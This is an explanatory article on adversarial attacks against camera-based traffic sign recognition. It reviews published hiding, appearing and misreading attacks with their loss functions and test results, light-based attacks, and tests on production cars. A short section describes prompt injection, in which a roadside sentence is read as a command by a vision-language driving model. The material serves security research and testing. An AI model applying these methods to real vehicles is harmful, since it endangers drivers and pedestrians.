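# Adversarial attacks on traffic sign recognition: the consequences of missed, false and misread signs, and how tests should weight them

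## What does a car do with a traffic sign, and how can it get one wrong?

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) uses a car's camera to find traffic signs and identify their type. Carmakers introduced it in 2008, at first only for speed limit signs, and it is now common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offer it. Since 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold to have intelligent speed assistance, which depends on knowing the current speed limit, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

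A car relies almost entirely on its camera to recognise traffic signs. Cameras remain the dominant sensor for signs because signs are small, depend on colour and carry their meaning in symbols, according to *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Radar and lidar (a laser scanner) usually add geometry or robustness but do not recognise what a sign means. Anyone who can change what the camera sees may therefore be able to change which rule the car follows.

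### From the camera to the brakes

A chain of programs connects a car's camera to its brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, built such a chain in a simulator and fed it detection rates they had measured on a real road. With their figures, we can trace how the chain handles one stop sign as a car approaches at 15 m/s (54 km/h, or about 34 mph).

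The car's camera takes a picture perhaps 20 times a second. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = f·L/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels, so it doubles in size each time the distance halves. At constant speed, the number of frames that show the sign at size s falls as 1/s², so the sign is very small in most of the frames that show it.

The **detector** is a neural network that draws a box around each thing that looks like a sign and gives it a type and a score. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, work in a single pass and are usually faster. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then examine them, and are usually more accurate. The choice matters a lot at a distance. In phone footage of an unaltered stop sign, YOLO v5 found the sign in 98.7% of frames at 20 to 25 m, 52.3% at 30 to 35 m and none beyond 40 m. Faster R-CNN found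 it in every frame out to 45 m.

Finding a sign and identifying its type are different tasks. In some systems the detector does both, while others pass the detected box to a separate classifier network. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features*, a 2026 paper on a detector with added classification branches, points out that a detector can place the box correctly and still assign the wrong class, because different signs share colours and shapes.

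One frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links detections over time. It starts a track once the detector has found the sign in H frames in a row, and deletes the track once the sign has been absent for R frames in a row. Wang and colleagues took H = 4 and R = 6 from Baidu's driving software Apollo, and H = 4 and R = 40 from a research paper. At 20 frames a second and 15 m/s, the car travels 3 m in the four frames needed to start a track. The tracker then deletes the track after 4.5 m without a detection if R = 6, and after 30 m if R = 40.

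**Map.** A car with a suitable map can compare the tracked sign with a stored one. Designs differ in which takes precedence. Autoware, an open-source driving system, relies on the map for this step. According to Autoware's *Stop Line*, its planning module takes the stop line's position from the map, not the camera. Under the map-drawing rules in Autoware's *Stop line*, the mapmaker must also link the line to a stop sign, or the car will not stop there.

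**Planner.** The Autoware module finds the point where the planned path crosses the stop line, moves that point back by a safety margin plus the distance to the car's front end, and sets the planned speed beyond it to zero. Once the car has stood still for the required time, the module lets it continue.

**Brakes.** A controller turns the planned speed into braking. How hard the car must brake depends on how far away the sign was when the detector first found it. During the reaction time t, which covers the tracker's wait, the planning and the build-up of brake pressure, the car travels a distance v·t at its full speed v. From the distance d it has d − v·t left. A car that slows at a constant rate a stops in v²/(2a), and setting the two equal gives the required deceleration:

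a = v² / (2(d − v·t))

At 15 m/s and t = 0.3 s, the car travels 4.5 m before it begins to slow. Stopping within 60 m then requires braking at about 2 m/s², and stopping within 25 m requires about 5.5 m/s². Wang and colleagues used 3.4 m/s² as a safe rate and 6.0 m/s² as the maximum. The car needs about 38 m to stop at the safe rate and about 23 m at the maximum. If it has between 23 and 38 m, it can still stop, but only by braking harder than the safe rate.

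Even without an attack, YOLO v5 leaves the car little margin for braking. The detector found the sign in 52.3% of frames at 30 to 35 m and 89.4% at 25 to 30 m. If the frames are independent, the probability of detecting the sign in a given run of four frames is about 7% in the farther band and 64% in the nearer one. The track most likely begins in the nearer band, and the car must then brake at 4.4 to 5.5 m/s². These distances do not carry over to a production car, which has a different camera and a different network. But in any car, recognising a sign late has some of the same effect as missing it, because the car must brake harder and, past some point, cannot brake hard enough.

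### Display, assistance and driverless driving

The effect of an error depends on what the car does with the sign it reads. Many cars only inform the driver. Toyota's owner's manual page *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* describes a function that displays signs, including stop and yield signs, and sounds a buzzer if the car exceeds the displayed speed limit. The function does not brake, so an error affects the car's motion only if the driver acts on it, and the driver can still see the road.

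The dashboard also doesn't always show what the camera has recognised. According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, the car displays a stop sign only at about 30 km/h or slower, and only if the camera recognises the sign as one meant for that car. At 54 km/h, the car would not display a stop sign even if the camera had read it correctly. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests of production cars, all three models that could show speed limits did so only once the car was passing the sign. A tester who relies on the screen needs to know these rules before counting a blank screen as a missed sign.

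Driver assistance goes further and changes the car's speed. The European Union's (2023) rules on intelligent speed assistance list sound, vibration and haptic feedback separately from speed control, so the same reading of a sign can lead to a beep in one car and a lower speed in another. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a function that slows a Model S to a halt at stop signs while cruise control or automatic steering is on. The function relies mainly on cameras, supported by map data, though the manual warns that even the latest maps lack some signs. The driver has to catch errors in both directions, because the manual says the car will not slow for a junction if no red stop line appears on the display, and may slow unexpectedly if the system wrongly detects a stop sign.

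A driverless car has no driver to catch sign-recognition errors, and the usual substitute is better prior knowledge. Waymo (2020), which operates such cars, wrote that its maps include stop signs and speed limits everywhere it drives, and that its cars compare live sensor data with the map to notice changes. If a sticker hides a mapped stop sign from the camera, the sign is still on the map. A newly installed sign or a temporary one at roadworks has no such backup, so the camera matters most there. This is Waymo's description of its own design, and it gives no figures for how often the map and camera disagree or which one prevails.

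### The three errors

A missed sign, or false negative, is a real sign that the system does not report. A false sign, or false positive, is a sign that the system reports where none applies to the car. A misread sign, or misclassification, is a real sign that the system detects but gives the wrong type or value. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), which deals mainly with other road users, similarly separates uncertainty about whether an object exists from uncertainty about its class.

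A confusion matrix can show all three errors in one table. It has a row for each true sign and a column for each reported sign, and each cell counts how often that pair occurred. For traffic signs, it also needs a "no sign" row and a "no sign" column. The example below uses invented numbers for a drive past 100 signs of each type.

| True sign | Reported: stop | Reported: limit 30 | Reported: limit 80 | Reported: no sign |
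|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 90 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Limit 30 | 0 | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| Limit 80 | 0 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| No sign | 3 | 4 | 2 | – |

The diagonal holds the 268 correct readings. The last column holds the 18 missed signs, and the bottom row holds the 9 false ones. The other cells off the diagonal hold the 14 misread signs. The bottom-right corner is empty because there is no natural way to count the places where no sign stood and the system reported none.

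Many evaluations score each sign type separately, which counts misread signs twice. For example, the two stop signs that the system reported as a limit of 30 count as misses in the score for stop signs and as false signs in the score for the limit of 30. Adding up the scores for the three types gives 32 misses and 23 false signs, or 55 errors, although the system made only 41. The difference is the 14 misread signs. Both parts of such an error also affect the car, which gets no instruction to stop and is given a speed limit that isn't there.

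The definition of a false sign includes the words "that applies to the car" because a real sign can also belong in the bottom row. Toyota's manual lists limits for a frontage road, signs meant for trucks and stickers on the back of the vehicle ahead. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* adds signs on a nearby road and other numbers that the system takes for a speed limit. Some designs judge relevance as a separate step. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that labels each sign with attributes, including whether it matters for the car's own path, and passes only the relevant signs to the planner. If the system wrongly labels a sign irrelevant, the car misses it even though the camera saw it clearly.

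A missed sign also gives later steps nothing to check. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, a 2025 paper, describes a car driven by a language model. The sign module sends the model a short text for each sign it detects and an empty text when it detects none, so the model gets the same input when the module misses a stop sign as when there is no sign. A false or misread sign does produce a text, which a later step can compare with a map.

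All of these errors can happen without an attacker. Toyota's list of causes includes dirt, fading, a bent sign and a tree in front of the sign. In a road test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, an MG ZS displayed the wrong speed limit one time in four, Auto Express reports. Thatcham thinks the cameras, the map data and the way cars combine them could be improved, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

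### The confidence threshold

The detector gives each box a score from 0 to 1, and the system reports only boxes that score above a chosen value, the confidence threshold. Suppose a stretch of road has four real signs, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.35, and the detector also draws boxes around a round advertisement (0.60), a shop sign (0.40) and a hubcap (0.20).

| Threshold | Real signs reported | Missed signs | False signs |
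|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold can only add boxes. Some will contain real signs with low scores, so misses go down, and some will contain other objects, so false signs go up. No threshold in this example eliminates both errors, because the advertisement scores higher than two of the real signs. A better detector would separate the scores of real signs and other objects more cleanly. With a given detector, the engineer can only choose a threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

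A distant sign tends to score low, so a lower threshold often means an earlier detection. If lowering the threshold moves the first detection of the stop sign from 25 m to 35 m, the required deceleration at 15 m/s falls from 5.5 to 3.7 m/s². The tracker's settings involve a similar trade-off. A larger H filters out objects that look like a sign for a frame or two, but it also delays confirmation of every real sign.

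Adjusting the threshold helps much less with misread signs. If the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit with a score of 0.9, that detection passes any reasonable threshold. Lowering the threshold may also turn a missed sign into a misread one, if the low-scoring box has the wrong sign type.

### Errors made on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. For traffic signs, the altered input is often a physical object, such as a sign with a sticker on it or a printed poster that covers the whole sign. In the matrix, a hiding attack moves a real sign into the "no sign" column, and an appearing attack adds an entry to the "no sign" row. Other attacks move a sign from its own column to another type's column.

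How much the attacker knows about the target model makes a large difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 paper on patches that look like logos or street art, assumes this and describes the assumption as common in the field. An attacker who knows the network's internal values can calculate how each change to a sticker would shift the detector's score, and keep adjusting the sticker until the score for a real sign falls below the threshold or the score for a fake one rises above it.

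Carmakers do not publish their networks, so an attacker usually has to fool a production car without knowing how its network works. In a black-box transfer attack, he designs a sticker on a model he can inspect, called a surrogate, and then uses it on one he cannot. The attack works if the two models share a weakness. Wang and colleagues tested production cars this way in 2024, with YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. A sticker with a high white-box success rate, measured on a model the attacker can inspect, may still fail on a production car, which runs an unknown network and may also keep a sign in memory until it drives past.

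## How do attackers make a sign disappear, appear or change its meaning?

Developers train a neural network by defining a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong, and adjusting the network's internal values until the loss is small. An attacker adjusts the picture instead, using a loss that is small when the network makes the error the attacker wants. A computer calculates the gradient, which is how a small change to each pixel would affect this loss, then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Calculating the gradient requires the network's internal values, so nearly all of these attacks begin as white-box attacks.

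### One loss for each error

A detector such as YOLO v5 gives each candidate box a probability P that it contains any object, and a probability V for each sign type. The system multiplies P by the highest V and compares the product with its confidence threshold. A 640 by 640 pixel image yields 25,200 candidate boxes, most of them unrelated to the sign, so the attacker first selects the few that overlap it. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) then gave each kind of error its own loss, averaged over the selected boxes and many training images.

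| Attack | Resulting error | Term to make small | Must resemble the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Missed sign | 1/(1 − P) | Yes |
| Appearing | False sign | 1/(P · V of the chosen type) | No |
| Misreading as any other type | Misread sign | 1/P + 1/(1 − V of the true type) | Yes |
| Misreading as a chosen type | Misread sign | 1/P + 1/(V of the chosen type) + terms for the other types | Yes |

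The hiding term is 10 when P is 0.9, 2 when P is 0.5 and about 1.1 when P is 0.1, so it has the most effect on the boxes where the detector is most confident. The appearing term is 100 when both probabilities are 0.1 and about 1.2 when both are 0.9. Both misreading losses include 1/P, which keeps the object probability high. Without it, the detector might miss the sign instead of misreading it.

If the altered sign has to resemble the original, the attacker adds the squared difference between the two images to the loss. A constant weights this difference against the rest of the loss, and a stronger attack makes the change more visible. An attack that makes a sign appear starts from a blank image, so there is no original to resemble.

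Some of these objectives are harder to achieve than others. To hide a sign, an attacker only has to push either P or the true type's V low enough that their product falls below the threshold. To make a sign appear, the attacker has to raise both at once on an object that has none of the sign's features. To make a sign read as a chosen type, the attacker has to keep P high while replacing one type with another. This suggests that hiding attacks should transfer to unknown networks more easily than the other two, but the experiments only partly support that expectation.

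### Averaging over the approach

A pattern that fools a network in one picture often fails when the camera moves a little. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of optimising the pattern for one view, the attacker optimises its average effect over a whole range of views:

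maximise over x′:  E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. E is the average over all transformations in the chosen range. The first part rewards a high probability for the target class. The second part penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

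A computer cannot evaluate every possible view, so it estimates the average from a few random transformations at each step. It applies them to the current pattern, runs the network on each result and averages the gradients. Changes that help in one view but hurt in the others mostly cancel out, leaving a pattern that works fairly well across the range of views.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs this way, each with a randomly chosen target class. An image classifier picked the target class in an average of 96.4% of 1,000 random views of each photograph. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball as an espresso, the intended target, in 59 of 100 photographs.

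The wider the range of views in which an attack must work, the larger the change to the object has to be. This is why attacks on road signs use visible stickers and posters instead of the invisible changes known from digital images. An attack's average success across views also doesn't show where it fails. A pattern that works in every near view and no far view may have the same average as one that works in half of all views, but the first leaves a long stretch of road on which the car reads the sign correctly.

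### A stop sign that reads as a speed limit

At about the same time, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, developed a similar method for road signs. They called it Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for a change δ to the sign that solves

minimise over δ:  λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

The mask M is zero outside the area of the sticker, so only that area changes. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. J is the misreading loss, which is small when the network f classifies the sign as the chosen wrong type y*. The images xᵢ include simulated variations as well as real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulation may leave out some physical effects. Tᵢ moves and rotates the sticker to match the sign in each photograph.

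The attack causes misread signs and assumes white-box access. Eykholt and colleagues tested it on two networks of their own, one trained on 17 types of American sign and the other on German signs plus the American stop sign. They photographed the altered stop signs at 15 combinations of distance (1.5 to 12 m) and angle, then filmed them from a car moving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h).

When a poster covered the whole stop sign, the first network classified it as "speed limit 45" in every photograph and every sampled video frame. With stickers alone, it did so in all the photographs and 84.8% of the sampled frames. Some of these results were close, such as at 1.5 m and an angle of 15 degrees, where the speed limit scored 0.39 and the stop sign 0.30. The second network classified a stop sign with stickers as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

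However, both networks were classifiers. The researchers found each sign and cropped it out by hand before the network received the picture.

### Would a moving detector be fooled?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois made the sharpest early criticism in July 2017. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they argued that a car sees a sign from many distances and that an altered sign would mislead it at only a few of them, so a simple majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

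They printed stop signs on office paper, altered them with three attack methods of the time, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 m to imitate a real sign several metres away. With the strongest method, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones at 0.5 m. At 1.5 m it detected 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. They also drove a car towards larger printed signs. The detector rarely made mistakes, and the only notable one was identifying an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames.

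These experiments are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. None of the three attack methods averaged over different views, so they tested only the kind of attack that expectation over transformation was meant to replace. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack on the detector needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to the sign. A detector that finds only 28% of unaltered signs also leaves little room for an attack to show an effect.

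Their second paper made a stronger case. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the images and videos of the RP2 signs. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. The paper offers several explanations:

- Cropping tightly to the sign and resizing the result removes most of the variation in size and angle that a detector has to deal with.
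- RP2's classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had to change fewer pixels than he would with a detector.
- A detector's boxes rarely fit a sign exactly, so the pattern lands in a different position within the box each time.
- A detector also sees the sign's surroundings.

Eykholt and colleagues' results lend some support to the point about cropping. When they cropped the images loosely and partly at random, the first network read an average of 70% of the stop signs as the chosen speed limit, and the second read 60% that way. Loose cropping made it harder to choose the error but did little to prevent errors, since the first network still got 90% of the signs wrong in some way and the second got all of them wrong.

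The October paper claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry presented such patterns themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They designed each pattern to lower the average score that Faster R-CNN gave the sign across frames from videos filmed while approaching stop signs. The patterns worked reliably in digital video. When printed and mounted on a real sign, two of the three fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, escaped detection in the drive-by video, though they thought that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign might have helped.

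### Attacks designed for detectors

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with expectation over transformation. This two-stage detector can propose several regions that cover the same sign, and the attack has to make it misclassify all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the misreading loss over the proposed regions as well as over the random views. The step that discards surplus regions has no usable gradient, so they ran it first and held the remaining regions fixed while updating the pattern.

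They had white-box access and tried to make the detector misread signs. They placed each altered sign next to an unaltered stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph (8 to 24 km/h), counting only detections with a score of at least 0.3. The detector found the unaltered sign in every frame. The table shows the results for the altered signs.

| Intended reading | Frames | Wrong object reported | Stop sign reported | Nothing reported |
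|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 1 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 6 | 0 | 361 |

The detector reported nothing in 859 of the 1,217 frames (71%), so an attack optimized to make it misread signs mostly made it miss them. The error that reaches the car can differ from the one the attacker intended, and a test that records only whether the attack "succeeded" does not show this difference.

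The signs' success depended heavily on the network Chen and colleagues had designed them to fool. The team tested seven other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of each sign. Six detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign from the last row of the table. The "person" sign worked better as an attack, and three detectors found a stop sign in four or fewer of its photographs.

The RP2 group also answered the objection in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), with a version of the attack that makes YOLO v2 miss a stop sign, again with white-box access. With stickers, the detector missed the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. With a full poster, it missed the sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The paper also includes an appearing attack, a patch that makes YOLO v2 report a stop sign where there is none.

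Attackers can make a sign appear without tampering with a real traffic sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes a method that alters harmless signs and advertisements so that a network classifies them as a traffic sign of the attacker's choice. The reported success rates exceed 95% in simulation and with printed examples, which the researchers also tried in drive-by tests.

### Longer distances and wider angles

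The detector attacks of early 2018 worked at up to about 12 m and mostly from straight ahead. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended this to 25 m and 60 degrees, for both hiding and appearing attacks. The method is usually called SIB. They designed their patterns with white-box access to YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. For hiding, they minimised

α · C + β · p + c / D

where C is the detector's confidence that the box holds an object, p is the probability of a stop sign, and α, β and c are weights. D measures how far the altered sign's features differ from the original's in the network's inner layers. Making c/D small makes D large, so the attack disrupts the sign's features before they reach the final layer. In tests on YOLO v3 from straight ahead, at 5 to 25 m, this addition raised the average success rate from 53% to 60%.

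Zhao and colleagues noticed that detectors find a stop sign more easily when it is outdoors and on a pole, so they optimised their patterns on realistic street scenes instead of random backgrounds. This brought a larger gain, raising the success rate from 31% to 53% on YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. For the same reason, indoor tests overstate the attack's success. Against a stop sign on a pole, the hiding attack on YOLO v3 succeeded in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors.

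For appearing attacks, they nested one pattern inside another. The whole poster acts on the part of the detector that detects small objects when seen from far away, but up close the poster looks too large and only the central pattern does so. A single pattern would have to work at very different sizes.

In road tests at 30 km/h, the hiding attack succeeded in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads, while the appearing attack succeeded in 76% and 78% respectively. Hiding worked better from afar, averaging 89% at 20 to 25 m and 70% at 10 to 15 m, because the detector gets more information from a nearby sign. Appearing worked better close up, where the camera could resolve the pattern. Both effects reduce the distance left for braking, because the car may detect a hidden stop sign only at close range and a fake one only at the last moment.

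### Four attacks on the same detector

Jia and colleagues ran all four attacks from the first table against YOLO v5, in a study that others call FTE. Besides the usual transformations, they simulated blur and low resolution to match what a camera in a moving car records. They tested at distances up to 30 m and angles up to 60 degrees to either side, in sun, under cloud and at night. The attacks hid a real 40 km/h speed limit sign, changed it to any other type of sign or changed it to a 60 km/h limit. The appearing attack created a 5 km/h limit.

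They then tested the same patterns on four detectors that had not been used to design them. The table gives the success rates in per cent. The YOLO v5 figures come from a car driving at 20 to 30 km/h, and the others from footage taken straight ahead of the sign.

| Attack | YOLO v5 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 96.5 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 71.0 | 97.6 |
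| Appearing | 60.5 | 54.7 | 28.2 | 11.9 | 19.7 |
| Misreading as any other type | 90.5 | 99.8 | 100 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| Misreading as a limit of 60 | 92.9 | 58.6 | 46.4 | 2.0 | 0 |

The results fit the expectation that hiding attacks transfer most easily. They worked on every detector, while attacks meant to make a sign read as a chosen type failed almost completely on two. An attacker who doesn't know the network may still cause an error but has much less control over which one.

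The study's misreading rates are not directly comparable with its hiding and appearing rates, because they count only frames in which the detector read the unaltered sign correctly, whereas the other rates count every frame. The transfer between detectors is also less impressive than it looks, because all five learned from the same collection of sign images, which probably gave them more weaknesses in common than YOLO v5 would share with a carmaker's network.

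SIB's transfer results also contradict the simple ranking. Hiding patterns designed on YOLO v3 worked in only 9% of outdoor frames on another detector, Mask R-CNN, while the appearing pattern worked in 56.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which would make them hard to hide from it and easy to fake. Changing the confidence threshold involves the same trade-off.

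Transfer also depended on the choice of surrogate. Hiding patterns designed on Faster R-CNN had outdoor success rates of 58% to 78% on other detectors and transferred far better than those designed on YOLO v3. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack*, the 2025 paper on patches that look like logos, attributes the poor transfer of SIB and FTE to patterns that fit their surrogate too closely.

The white-box results can be reproduced. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt three of the hiding attacks for their 2024 study, they measured success rates of 60.5% for RP2 (originally 63.5%), 84.5% for SIB (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (originally 98.8%). These are model-level rates, meaning the share of frames in which the attack fools the network.

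### Patches along the edge

Most stickers cover the part of the sign that carries its meaning, such as the digits of a speed limit, which is also where drivers look. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, instead confined the change to a strip along the sign's edge. Software traces the sign's outline, and a neural network generates a pattern for the strip. The loss function favours patterns that cause a misreading and match the rest of the sign in colour, texture and fine detail.

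The attack causes misread signs. Ji and colleagues designed it with white-box access to four sign-recognition networks, tested how well the patterns transferred between them, and photographed printed examples from different distances and angles. They report a success rate of up to 90%. But the target networks are classifiers, as in the RP2 study, so the objection of October 2017 applies here too. A classifier assigns a type to an image of a sign, so testing one cannot show whether a detector would find the sign in a street scene or miss it because of the pattern.

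### Attacks with light

An attacker can also change a sign's appearance without touching it. Ji and colleagues list attacks that use projectors, lasers, neon light, reflected light and shadows. Most are meant to make the system misread a sign. A projector can also create a false sign on a surface that had none.

Light attacks have the same objective as stickers, but the attacker controls only a few properties of a shadow or beam, such as its outline or colour, rather than thousands of individual pixels. This limits what he can do to the image, but it also makes the search short enough that he can try many variants and keep the best. He needs only the network's outputs for this, not its gradients, so light attacks do not have to be white-box.

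Attacks that use light work from a distance, can be switched off and leave no trace, whereas a sticker stays on the sign until someone notices it. According to Ji and colleagues, the disadvantages are the cost of the equipment, defences that look for the attack's optical signature, and a strong dependence on the lighting at the scene. An attack that works in the shade may fail in full sun.

People cannot see the light from an infrared laser, but a camera without a good infrared filter detects it, and its image may show a bright patch on a sign that looks normal to everyone on the road. Whether the attack works depends on the camera's hardware as much as on the network, so a result for one camera does not carry over to a car with a different filter.

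### Words as instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text. The model reads its developers' instructions and also any writing that the camera picks up. If it does not distinguish between them, it may treat a sentence on a roadside board as a command, which security researchers call prompt injection.

The attacker needs no gradients for this and may need no knowledge of the network. He writes an ordinary sentence that the model can read, and can refine the wording by testing it on a similar model. People can read the sentence too, but a passer-by may think it is just an odd notice.

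The confusion matrix covers only some of the resulting errors. If the model mistakes the board for a traffic sign, it has reported a false sign. But it may correctly recognise a real stop sign, mention it in its answer and then follow the words on the board instead. A test that scores only sign recognition would count that as a success. A separate sign module that reports only types from a fixed list would not pass on the words on the board, but the model could still read them if it also received the camera image.

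## Do the attacks work on cars that people can buy?

Hiding attacks that work well on academic networks mostly fail on production cars. The main evidence is the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, the first to try several attacks on several car models. Only two earlier studies of stickers and posters had tested a production car, and each used one car model and tried each pattern once.

Appearing attacks have been tested less on production cars, but have been more successful. One reason may be that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it.

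### Three hiding attacks, four cars

Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks because a missed sign defeats the purpose of the function. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the only hiding attacks that had already worked in physical tests against networks they weren't built on. They built each attack on two surrogate networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and an American 25 mph speed limit sign, which gave them 12 altered signs.

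The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and name five models without saying which one they did not test: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both. That makes five recognition functions across the four cars, and six altered signs for each gave 30 combinations to test.

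The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 m from the sign, too far away to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each combination. The attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. They could not have taken the signs from a map, because the researchers had put them on the roof only temporarily.

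In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in every run. The other two, RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLO v5, succeeded in every run, both against C2's stop sign function. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported that 18.9% (RP2), 46.1% (SIB) and 89.8% (FTE) of attacks transferred to other networks, or 51.6% on average. The comparison is rough, since model-level rates usually count camera frames and the new rate counts combinations of sign and car. The attacks also ranked differently. FTE had the highest published rate and had reportedly fooled one production car of an unnamed model, but it failed on all four cars here.

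C2's stop sign function was easier to fool than expected from the published transfer rates, but an attacker could hardly have predicted which adversarial sign would work. RP2 failed on C2 when built on YOLO v5, and SIB failed when built on Faster R-CNN. Neither attack hid the speed limit sign from C2. Wang and colleagues do not know why C2 was so vulnerable, but they suggest that it may run an older network or that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms. If the maker did that by setting a high confidence threshold, a sticker would only have to lower a real sign's score a little to hide the sign.

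The study estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts the sales of all five brands, including the one that was not tested, and assumes that one model represents everything a brand sells. Without the untested brand, the share is between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was.

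### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues looked into why so many attacks failed and found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. The researchers call this spatial memorization. An ordinary tracker, by contrast, drops a sign within about three seconds of losing sight of it.

The researchers parked the car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the empty spot. If the car had stored a speed limit, the limit would appear on the display as the car passed the spot. If it had stored a stop sign, the symbol would stay on the display until the car passed. They ran each version three times.

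C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after 60 seconds, but C1 never did. The table shows these results alongside those of the hiding attacks.

| Car and sign | Hiding attacks that succeeded | Sign still in memory after 60 s? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, limit 25 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, limit 25 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, limit 25 | 0 of 6 | Yes |

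Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed, but it can't be the only one. C1 had no memory of stop signs and still detected all six altered ones. The only car that missed any was C2, which did have this memory, so the two successful patterns must have prevented detection during the whole approach. Differences between the cars' networks probably matter at least as much as memory.

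For misread signs, the effect of memory depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work at long range, where the car first detects the sign. If later readings replace it, a speed limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. With a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternate, or both at once. Wang and colleagues described these possibilities but did not test them.

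### How memory changes the odds

Suppose a car needs to see a sign for a time t to memorise it. At speed v it travels v·t in that time, so an approach of length d contains

m = d / (v·t)

segments, and each one gives the car a chance to memorise the sign. Let x be the probability that an attack succeeds in any one segment, and assume that the segments are independent.

A hiding attack has to succeed in all m segments, because the car will remember the sign if it detects it in even one. The attack therefore succeeds with probability x^m. An appearing attack has to succeed in only one segment. It fails in all m with probability (1 − x)^m, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m.

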